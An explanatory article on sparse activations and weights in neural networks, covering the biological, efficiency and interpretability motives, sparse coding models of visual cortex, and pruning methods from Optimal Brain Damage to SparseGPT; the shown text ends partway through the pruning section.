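# Sparse activations and weights in neural networks: the motives of biological plausibility, efficiency and interpretability

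## What sparsity is, and three reasons for wanting it

A neural network is sparse when most of its weights or most of its activations are zero. Weights are the numbers the network learns in training, and if most of them are zero, most of the possible connections between its parts are missing. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, and if most of them are zero, most of its parts are inactive at any given moment. Ordinary training requires neither kind of sparsity, and researchers call a network trained without such a constraint dense. They have wanted sparse networks for three reasons: brains seem to work that way, a computer can in principle skip a multiplication by zero, and a network with fewer working parts may be easier to understand.

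### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

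A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights between two layers form a matrix with one entry for each input-neuron pair. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting representation and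 the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP layer handles each token separately. It contains the neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream.

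Whether the residual stream contains zeros depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, changing all its numbers, and rotate the weights around it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. MLP activations cannot be freely rotated in this way, because ReLU acts on each neuron individually. This is one reason so much of the work on sparse activations concerns MLP layers.

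### Two kinds of zero

Weight sparsity means that most connections between neurons have a weight of zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero, or nearly zero, on any one input. Which neurons are silent depends on the input, so a neuron that is silent on a recipe may fire on a line of computer code. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, draws much the same distinction between "model" and "ephemeral" sparsity.

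The words "or nearly zero" cover recent language models, most of which use smoother functions than ReLU. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that such models have many tiny activations but no strict zeros. One exception is the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H, which applies ReLU and squares the result. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7% of the activations in the model's feed-forward layers were zero.

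The literature often uses two measures, L0, which counts the nonzero entries in a list of numbers, and L1, which adds up their absolute values. If five neurons output 5, 0, 3, 0.1 and 0, the L0 is 3 and the L1 is 8.1. People usually mean L0 when they talk about sparsity, but it is awkward to train on because shrinking the 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't change L0, so training has no slope to follow. L1 falls a little with every such step, which makes it a convenient substitute, but it also falls when the 5 shrinks to 4, which doesn't make the outputs any sparser.

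A cruder method is TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the five neurons output 5, 0, 3, 0 and 0. TopK fixes the number of active neurons in advance, regardless of the input. Szatkowski and colleagues instead keep the smallest set of entries that makes up at least a chosen share of the L1 norm. With a share of 95%, this also keeps the 5 and the 3, but it might keep one entry or four on another input.

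### What the zeros could save

Take a layer of 4,000 neurons that feeds 1,000 outputs. Every output needs one multiplication per neuron, so the dense version needs 4 million.

| Nonzero weights | Active neurons | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| all | all | 4,000,000 |
| 1% | all | 40,000 |
| all | 5% | 200,000 |
| 1% | 5% | about 2,000 |

The two savings multiply because a multiplication is needed only when both the weight and the activation are nonzero. The 200 active neurons have 200,000 possible connections, and if 1% of those exist, about 2,000 multiplications remain. The number is approximate because the surviving weights might cluster on the busiest neurons. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) makes the same argument with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the activations, which leave a hundredth of the work. With dense weights and the activity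 that *BitSparse* measured in Nemotron-H, the example layer would need roughly 290,000 multiplications.

These figures count arithmetic operations, and the savings in time can be much smaller because ordinary processors work best on regular blocks of numbers. Hunter and colleagues report that removing 95% of the weights typically makes a network less than four times faster on a CPU, where the arithmetic alone would suggest twenty. The table also leaves out the work of finding which neurons are active. Under TopK, the network has to compute all 4,000 sums before it can discard 3,800 of them.

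Activation sparsity does not reduce the memory needed to store the model, since any neuron may be needed for the next input, although *ActTail* (2026) notes that the computer need not fetch the weights attached to a silent neuron. Weight sparsity does reduce it, by an amount that depends on where the zeros fall. In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can fall anywhere, so the computer has to store the position of each remaining weight as well as its value. In the example, the original 4 million weights take 8 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the computer simply writes down each position, the 40,000 remaining weights need another 22 bits each and take 190 kilobytes in total, a 42-fold saving instead of a hundredfold one.

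Structured sparsity arranges the zeros in regular blocks that hardware can skip. Its extreme form removes whole neurons, and with them whole rows or columns of the weight matrix. Hoefler and colleagues observe that this leaves a smaller, essentially dense network. Removing weights or neurons, during or after training, is called pruning.

### Features and circuits

In work on the third motive, interpretability, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quotation" or "past tense". A network would be easiest for people to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many different unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network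 stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

A circuit is the subset of neurons and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. They found that two MLP neurons and one attention head were enough to determine whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, the other distinguishes the two types, and the head carries the type forward to where the text closes.

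To check a claim like this, researchers ablate, or switch off, part of the network by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what depends on it. A proposed circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit or explanation matches what the full network does. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) computes it by dividing the probability that the circuit alone gives to the expected next word by the probability that the full network gives to it. Such scores depend on the kind of ablation as well as on the circuit. Gao and colleagues, who set ablated parts to their average value, concede that their test is imperfect.

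### What would count as success

If the motive is biological plausibility, a sparse network succeeds when its activity or wiring resembles what has been measured in brains. Hunter and colleagues give rough targets for the neocortex, where on average fewer than 2% of neurons fire for a given input and the density of local connections is often below 5%. Matching a percentage is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can choose K to hit 2%. It would be stronger evidence if a network developed the kinds of response that physiologists record from real cells without anyone building them in.

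Sparsity makes a network more efficient if it reduces time, memory or energy at equal quality. The quality condition matters because it is easy to make a network use fewer resources if its accuracy is allowed to fall. Hoefler and colleagues report that pruning can make models 10 to 100 times smaller "without significant loss of accuracy", though they describe the corresponding gains in computation and energy as theoretical. Szatkowski and colleagues make equal quality measurable by defining critical sparsity as the highest level at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. A sparse network should also be compared with a smaller dense network, not only with the dense network it started from, because the smaller one might do the job just as well.

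Interpretability is the hardest of the three to define. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trying to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a more testable standard, under which someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Sparsity might give people fewer and clearer parts to read, and researchers usually measure the number and clarity of those parts instead of understanding itself.

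To measure "fewer", Gao and colleagues count the connections in the smallest circuit that can do a task, though they say circuit size is only a proxy. To measure "clearer", Korznikov and colleagues use a score called AutoInterp. A language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of them. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Guessing scores 0.5. The two measures can disagree, since a circuit of ten neurons is small even if nobody can say what any of them responds to, and ten thousand perfectly labelled neurons may still be too many to follow.

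Views on the third reason, interpretability, have changed. In 2021 Hoefler and colleagues noted that early work on tiny networks had reported that sparsity improved interpretability, but thought it remained to be seen whether this would hold for models with millions or billions of parameters. Five years later, the survey by Barez and colleagues lists feature-sparse, weight-sparse and attention-sparse training as ways to make a model interpretable by design.

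### Why one success does not bring the others

Sparsity can make a network more efficient without making it easier to interpret. In a mixture of experts, a layer consists of many sub-networks and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the layer is unused for that token. Korznikov and colleagues note that this design reduces arithmetic, as does restricting attention to some of the tokens, but the units that do run remain polysemantic. Pruning whole neurons can also save time and memory, but the resulting network may contain no zeros, in which case it is no more like a brain than it was before.

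A network can also be interpretable but inefficient. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable loss, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability. They also don't look much like cortex, since about one in four of their activations is nonzero, while Hunter and colleagues put the figure for the brain at under one in fifty.

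A biologically realistic network is not necessarily easy to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies that found neurons responding to several kinds of feature in both biological and artificial networks. A perfect copy of a piece of cortex would be biologically realistic by definition, but anyone examining it neuron by neuron would still find these polysemantic cells.

A single design decision can make a network more interpretable but less efficient. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which TopK lets only eight fire. Its neurons scored 0.866 on AutoInterp, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so the improvement comes from the sparsity and not from the extra width. But the dense model with the same loss has only 1,024 neurons per layer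 and, with a residual stream of 256 numbers, needs about 524,000 multiplications per token in each MLP layer. The sparse model needs about 2.1 million, four times as many, nearly all of them used to work out which eight neurons should fire.

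## Sparse coding in the brain and the first models of it

Neuroscientists were asking why most neurons in the brain stay silent long before anyone tried sparse activation in a language model. The vision scientist Horace Barlow argued in the 1960s and early 1970s that the brain represents sensory input with very few active neurons. His 1972 article *Single Units and Sensation* opens with five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. According to the second, the sensory system is organized to represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

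Those two aims conflict, because fewer active neurons can form fewer distinct patterns. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares three kinds of code. In a local code each neuron stands for one item, so 100 neurons can represent only 100 items. In a dense code about half the neurons are active, and each combination can have a different meaning. A hundred on/off neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations, but whatever reads the code has to take every neuron into account, and two patterns that occur together are hard to separate. A sparse code falls in between. If exactly five of the 100 neurons are active, there are about 75 million patterns, and whatever reads the code needs to find only those five. Each neuron still takes part in many patterns, so a sparse code need not give every concept its own neuron.

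### The energy argument

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike uses energy because the cell must then pump ions back across its membrane, and because the spike triggers further ion flows in the neurons that receive it. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated the energy used for signaling in rodents. They attributed 47% of it to the spikes themselves, 34% to the spikes' effects on receiving neurons and 13% to keeping neurons ready to fire. From these estimates they predicted that at most 15% of neurons would be active at once.

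Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did the calculation for the human cortex and got a much lower figure. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. He worked out the cortex's total energy supply from measurements of glucose consumption, and after subtracting the upkeep of resting cells and other uses, he had about 13% left for spikes. That is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. Even when Lennie chose extreme values that all favored a higher firing rate, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

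The early energy budgets wrongly assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a figure that came from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24, which other researchers had measured in mammalian cortex. The estimated share of signalling energy used for spikes fell from 47% to 21%, and the share used by receiving neurons rose to 50%. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* still attributes more than half of the brain's energy consumption to generating spikes.

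The correction weakens the energy argument only modestly, because the energy used at receiving neurons is also a result of spikes. Putting the new factor into Lennie's figures reduces the energy per spike by about a quarter and raises the average rate the energy budget allows from 0.16 to roughly 0.22 spikes per second. That rate would allow a strong signal in about one neuron in 220, still under 1%.

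A more serious limitation is that an energy budget restricts the total number of spikes, not how they are spread across neurons. An average of 0.16 spikes per second could come from a few neurons firing rapidly while the rest stay silent, as Lennie assumed for his one in 312, or equally from every neuron firing about once every six seconds. The budget therefore gives the brain a reason to use few spikes, and sparse coding is one way to do so. Engineers apply the same reasoning to brain-inspired chips, which can power down inactive neurons, as Aliyev, Svoboda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparsity-Aware Hardware-Software Co-Design of Spiking Neural Networks*.

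### The memory argument

A second argument concerns associative memory, in which a network stores patterns of activity and can later complete one from a fragment. The simplest learning rule, the Hebbian rule, strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are active together. Memories stored in the same connections interfere with each other.

In a network of 1,000 neurons with about a million possible connections, each either on or off, storing a pattern with 500 active neurons switches on about 250,000 connections, while storing one with 20 active neurons switches on about 400. Three random dense patterns are enough to turn on more than half of all the connections, after which stored patterns are hard to distinguish from others. It takes about 1,700 sparse patterns to turn on that many. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of sparse patterns, because a network that can also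 weaken connections handles dense patterns better, but in both kinds of network sparse patterns interfere with each other less.

Each sparse memory also holds less information. Choosing 500 neurons out of 1,000 can convey about 995 bits, while choosing 20 can convey about 138. It therefore matters whether one counts memories or bits, and Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) compute both in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*. Treves and Rolls (1991) found that sparser coding raises the number of patterns a network can retrieve but barely changes the total information it stores. This is useful for an animal that needs to keep many events apart. Sparse coding also suits simple hardware. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports that, as the patterns become very sparse, a Hebbian rule with on/off connections approaches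 the best capacity that any set of such connections could achieve.

### Learning a sparse code from photographs

The energy and memory arguments imply that a brain would benefit from a sparse code, but they don't specify what its neurons should respond to. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) addressed that question with a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. Many V1 neurons, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. The pattern of light that drives a neuron is its receptive field. Previous learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of such receptive fields from natural images.

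The model describes a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary:

image ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

Each φ is a patch-sized pattern of light and dark, and each coefficient a says how much of that pattern the image contains. The coefficients play the part of neural activity and change with every image, while the dictionary stays the same. Training looks for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise

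E = Σ (image − reconstruction)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures reconstruction error. The second runs over the coefficients and penalises activity, with λ setting the weight of the penalty and σ a fixed scale. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S and got similar results from all of them. One was the absolute value, which gives an L1 penalty. For a given sum of squares, all three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, two coefficients of 0.71 have almost the same sum of squares as a single coefficient of 1, but their L1 penalty is 1.42 instead of 1.

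Training alternates between two steps. The first, inference, holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for one image. Each coefficient settles where three influences balance: a good match between its pattern and the image pushes it up, other active coefficients with overlapping patterns push it down, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The second step, learning, holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the dictionary. It adds the part of the image that the reconstruction missed to each pattern, in proportion to that pattern's coefficient and averaged over many images, so the patterns in use when an error occurred change to reduce it.

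Doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the coefficients any sparser. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually rescaling the patterns so that every coefficient kept the same variance.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, after filtering the photographs to balance coarse and fine detail. The patterns started out random. After about 400,000 patches, most had become small, oriented, edge-like shapes at various positions and scales. The researchers then mapped each unit's receptive field with single spots of light, roughly as a physiologist might, and the receptive fields closely resembled the learned patterns.

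The patterns matched real neurons well but not exactly. They responded to a range of spatial frequencies averaging 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2. For comparison, Olshausen and Field also ran principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which images vary most. Its patterns spread over the whole patch, and most did not resemble any known cortical cell.

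This result supports the biological motive, because edges were not built into the model, but it does not establish that V1 minimises this objective. Olshausen and Field thought the result unsurprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structures, and another method that picks up the same structures might find the same edges. They also left open how to explain cells that respond to the direction of motion, or the highly nonlinear neurons of later visual areas.

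Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) extended the comparison to V2, the visual area that follows V1, with a sparse deep network. Khan and Stavness (2019), in *Sparseout*, cite such work as showing that networks with sparsity constraints learn filters resembling those in V1 and V2.

### Selection and shrinkage

The L1 penalty is simple enough to work through by hand. Take a single unit whose pattern matches the input with strength x, and choose its activity a to minimise

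½(x − a)² + λ|a|

with λ = 0.2. Suppose x is 0.9. While a is positive, raising it slightly changes the cost at a rate of (a − x) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ = 0.7. The cost there is 0.02 for the error plus 0.14 for the activity, or 0.16 altogether. Reporting the input accurately, with a = 0.9, would remove the error but cost 0.18.

Now suppose x is 0.15. The same formula would give −0.05, but the rate of change is positive for every a above zero, so any activity at all makes things worse. A negative activity would increase both the error and the penalty. The best choice is exactly 0. For any positive input, the rule is

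a = max(0, x − λ)

which is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −λ.

The penalty therefore selects inputs by setting the weak one to zero, but it also shrinks the strong one from its true value of 0.9 to 0.7. People want the selection, and the shrinkage is a side effect. Penalising the square of the activity instead, with a penalty of ½λa², would shrink 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.15 to 0.125 without setting either to zero.

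With several units, inference applies this threshold after units with overlapping patterns have reduced each other's match to the image. Suppose an image is exactly unit A's pattern, and unit B's pattern overlaps with it by 0.8. If each unit were treated separately, A's match of 1 would give an activity of 0.8, and B's match of 0.8 would give 0.6. In the full model, A still settles at 0.8, but this subtracts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from B's match. The remaining 0.16 is below the threshold, so B is inactive. An ordinary layer of ReLU neurons computes its outputs in one pass, without this competition. Researchers have since applied the sparse coding objective to the activations of language models, as Bricken (2025) describes in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*.

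### How sparse is the cortex?

The biological argument for sparsity depends on the brain actually coding sparsely. Foldiak and Endres note that physiologists commonly find it hard to identify any stimulus that strongly activates a given cortical neuron, especially in higher sensory areas. In a population of such selective neurons, most would be inactive at any given time.

Neurons can each fire rarely without belonging to a population in which few neurons fire at once. Foldiak and Endres give the example of perfectly correlated neurons. Each could be silent nearly all the time, yet whenever one fired they all would. The two measures of sparseness agree if the neurons are independent, but recording one neuron at a time cannot show whether they are.

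Khan and Stavness object that the studies supporting sparse coding recorded from passive subjects, and that the brain might not rely on sparsity during active tasks. If so, the low percentages of active neurons that engineers copy may hold only for passive subjects. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* also calls cortical sparse coding an unconfirmed hypothesis, though it accepts the argument that sparse coding saves energy.

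Lennie's energy budget suggests how far activity could rise. The brain's total energy consumption hardly changes with normal mental activity, so the whole cortex cannot become much more active at once, but a region in use can use more than its share of energy. Lennie estimated that 1.6% to 4% of neurons are active at any moment in strongly driven visual cortex, with the lower figure more likely. This is five to twelve times his average for the cortex as a whole. He also warned that recordings overstate activity because electrodes find active neurons more easily than silent ones. His figures allow for local increases in activity but are hard to reconcile with dense activity throughout the cortex.

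Even if the cortex is sparse, an artificial network may not benefit from imitating it. Khan and Stavness tested this with a method that randomly perturbs activations during training. Its parameter q encourages sparse activations when set below 2 and discourages them when set above 2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, an image classifier had an error rate of 7.58% at q = 1.5 and 3.63% at q = 2.5. Language models, however, did better with the sparser setting, which reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 62.7 to 60.57 on the Penn Treebank text collection.

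Sparsity hurt performance on images, where sparse coding had seemed most like the brain, and this is awkward for the biological motive. However, Khan and Stavness used a convolutional network for images and a recurrent network for text, and they acknowledge that the difference might come from the architectures rather than the tasks.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Olshausen and Field (2004) gave a longer list of benefits in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*: sparse codes increase memory capacity, use less energy, make the structure of natural signals explicit, and are easier to read out at later stages of processing. The last two sound like interpretability, but Olshausen and Field meant interpretation by other parts of the brain.

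A code that other parts of the brain can use easily may be hard for a person to interpret. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found that useful cortical neurons respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Such neurons might help when, for example, an animal must press a lever for a red circle or a green square, but not for a red square or a green circle. Suppose one neuron fires for red and another for square. A downstream neuron that compares a weighted sum of these two inputs with a threshold cannot solve the task, whatever the weights. Red alone and square alone must each push the sum over the threshold, so a red square, which activates both inputs, pushes it over too.

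Adding a third neuron that fires only for red squares lets the downstream neuron solve the task in a single step. The downstream neuron can give the red and square neurons a weight of 1 each and the new neuron a weight of −2. The total is then 1 for the two shapes that require a press and 0 for the other two.

One could still label that neuron "red square" and call it monosemantic. A neuron is harder to label if it responds somewhat to colour, somewhat to shape and differently to particular combinations of the two, and its responses may also change with the task. Other cells can make use of such a neuron's output even if a person examining it alone can't interpret it. Mixed selectivity is therefore one reason copying the brain need not yield one concept per neuron.

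### Sparse activity from noise

The classic models used a penalty to make activity sparse, which leaves open whether something else could produce sparsity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) removed the penalty and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images, or compressed descriptions of them, after adding random noise to the input. The loss measured only the difference between the output and the clean original. As the noise increased, up to a limit, fewer neurons fired for each image.

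The explanation is that the effect of noise on a ReLU neuron's output depends on what the neuron's sum would be without noise. Suppose the noise makes the sum vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the sum would be 0 without noise, ReLU removes only the negative half of the variation, so the average output is 0.4 when it should be 0. If the sum would be −2, noise rarely pushes it above the threshold, and the average output is below 0.01. At +2 the average is almost right, but the output still fluctuates with the noise. Noise therefore disturbs the output least when the sum is well below zero, and if the neuron has to fire, its sum should be well above zero.

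Bricken and colleagues also derive why training with noise pushes neurons to specialise in different features of the data. Two neurons with similar weights pick up the same noise and make the same errors, which add up in the reconstruction. The network learned negative biases that kept each neuron off by default. When it was trained on raw pixels with enough noise, many neurons developed edge-like receptive fields, and others responded to a spot and its surroundings, as some cells in the retina do.

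The sparsity mostly persisted when the noise stopped. In a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the baseline had 17%, 18% and 30% of neurons active in its three MLP layers. A model trained with strong noise and then without it had 6%, 2% and 13% active, with no significant loss of performance. The method worked poorly in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which never fire for any input and so are effectively pruned.

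Bricken and colleagues conclude that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding in brains, with energy savings as an added benefit. Their experiments show that noise is sufficient to produce sparse coding in certain artificial networks, which makes this explanation possible but doesn't establish that noise was the cause in brains. They concede that some noise in the brain depends on neural activity, unlike the random noise they used, and that they compared receptive fields only by eye. They also treat 15% as an estimate of the share of the brain's neurons that fire at a time, although Attwell and Laughlin had predicted it as an upper limit.

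The result weakens the argument that edge-like receptive fields show the brain is saving energy, because models trained on natural images develop such fields with either a penalty on activity or noise and no penalty. Bricken and colleagues measured the sparsity, but they only suggest that noisy training might also make neurons less polysemantic.

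## Removing weights to save memory and computation

Sparse coding makes activations sparse but leaves the weights dense. Research on removing weights began separately in the late 1980s. Saving computation was one aim, but the first papers, as Hoefler and colleagues note, concentrated on generalisation to new examples and on interpretability. Efficiency became a much larger concern after 2012, when image classifiers with tens of millions of weights came into use.

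### Which weights to remove

The obvious rule is to remove the smallest weights. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) proposed ranking them instead by saliency, the increase in loss that deleting a weight would cause. Deleting every weight in turn and running the training data again would take far too long, so Le Cun and colleagues predicted the increase from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the loss E changes by about

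δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ (δuᵢ)² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and the curvature hᵢᵢ is how quickly that slope changes as the weight changes. The last sum is over pairs of different weights, and hᵢⱼ describes how the two weights in a pair interact.

Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where all the slopes are zero, so the first sum disappears. They ignored interactions between weights, which removes the last sum. They also treated the loss as a parabola, so that nothing beyond these terms matters. Deleting a weight changes it by −uᵢ, which leaves

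saliency = ½ hᵢᵢ uᵢ²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. Removing the smallest weights first would delete the weight of 0.1, even though losing it does four times as much damage. Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the slopes, which training does anyway.

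Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a network that read handwritten postcode digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones. After retraining, the network performed almost as well without about 1,500 of its parameters. The predicted loss matched the actual loss for the first 800 or so deletions and then fell below it, partly because interactions between weights matter more as more of them are deleted.

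For example, suppose two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, always receive the same input of 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between their sum and 0.8. The loss has a curvature of 1 with respect to each weight, so their saliencies are 0.125 and 0.045. According to the formula, deleting both should raise the loss by 0.17, but it actually rises by ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. However, deleting the 0.3 and increasing the 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the loss unchanged.

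In *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that takes account of these interactions and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. NETtalk had used 18,000 weights, and the method produced a version with 1,560 that generalised better. The method is hard to scale because the number of interactions grows with the square of the number of weights. A network of 2,600 weights has more than 6 million interactions, and a language model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹.

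### Pruning by size and retraining

When pruning returned in the 2010s, many researchers went back to the simpler rule. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold and retrained the rest. They set the threshold for each layer separately, because some layers tolerate much more pruning than others. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error rate on ImageNet photographs stayed at about 42.8%. VGG-16, a larger image classifier, went from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, also without losing accuracy.

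Most of the savings from pruning depend on retraining. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. One round of pruning and retraining cut the number of weights by a factor of five, and several rounds cut it by a factor of nine. An L1 penalty during training pushes more weights close to zero, so it gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, but a squared (L2) penalty gave better accuracy after retraining.

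Pruning reduced computation less than it reduced the number of weights. With 11% of its weights left, AlexNet still needed 30% of its original arithmetic, even if multiplications by zero activations are also skipped. Han and colleagues could prune heavily in the fully connected layers, which contain most of the weights, but less in the convolutional layers, which account for most of the arithmetic because they reuse each weight at many positions in the image. Pruning also increased the total training time, since retraining the pruned network took 173 hours on top of the 75 hours spent training the original.

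### Lottery tickets

A sparse network usually learns badly from a random start. This makes it hard to train only the connections a network needs, even if it can work with a tenth of them. Han and colleagues found it better to keep the trained values of the remaining weights than to replace them with new random ones.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) describes another way to restart training after pruning. Frankle and Carbin recorded the random starting values of a network's weights, trained the network and deleted the smallest weights. They then reset each surviving weight to its recorded value and trained the sparse network, repeating the cycle to reach higher sparsity. The sparse networks matched the accuracy of the original in about as many training steps, and some learned faster and generalised better. The same connections did worse when trained from new random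 starting values.

Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, a dense network contains, before training, a small subnetwork that could have learned the task as well as the whole network. Frankle and Carbin call this subnetwork a winning ticket. Its connections and initial weights both matter, so a large network may train well partly because it contains many candidate subnetworks, one of which happens to start well.

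The experiment does not reduce the computation needed for training, because one has to train the dense network to identify which connections belong to the ticket. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, reducing the network to 11% of its original weights takes ten training runs. Frankle and Carbin hoped that later methods would find the tickets earlier, or reuse a ticket from one task on another.

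### Training that drops and regrows connections

Another approach keeps the network sparse throughout training but changes which connections it has. *Efficient Sparse Artificial Neural Networks* (Naji, Abtahi and Marvasti, 2021) describes one such method, sparse evolutionary training (SET). The network starts with a random selection of connections. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm removes some of the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections at random. Because the number of connections stays fixed, the network never needs the memory of a dense one.

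RigL, which Evci and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses the new connections by their gradients instead. A missing connection has a weight of zero, and its gradient is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero. This gradient equals the activation at one end of the connection multiplied by the error signal at the other. RigL adds the connections whose gradients are largest in absolute value. Calculating the gradient for every missing connection takes as much computation as a dense network would, so RigL does this only at intervals and trains sparsely in between.

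Naji and colleagues trained five-layer networks with a tenth of the possible connections on CIFAR-10. Their two variants of SET were 5% more accurate than the dense network and 3% more accurate than SET itself. A plain dense network of this kind easily memorises small photographs instead of learning general patterns, and having fewer connections makes that harder. The results are therefore encouraging but weak evidence about large language models, which are trained on far more varied data.

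### Pruning language models in one pass

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, and most research on pruning language models has tried to avoid it. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, prunes a trained model in a single pass. It handles one layer at a time and tries to keep that layer's outputs the same on a small sample of text. For each output, it minimises

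average of (Σ wᵢxᵢ − Σ ŵᵢxᵢ)²

where the xᵢ are the layer's inputs, the wᵢ its original weights and the ŵᵢ the pruned ones. If the only change is to delete weight i, this error is wᵢ² times the average of xᵢ². That is the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage* again, with the curvature now equal to twice the average squared input. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 10 therefore matters more than a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 1.

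Wanda, a simpler method, ranks weights in this way and leaves the remaining ones unchanged. SparseGPT also uses the interactions between weights and adjusts the remaining weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon did. This is feasible because the interactions depend only on the layer's inputs, so every output shares the same set. A layer with 4,096 inputs has about 17 million interactions.

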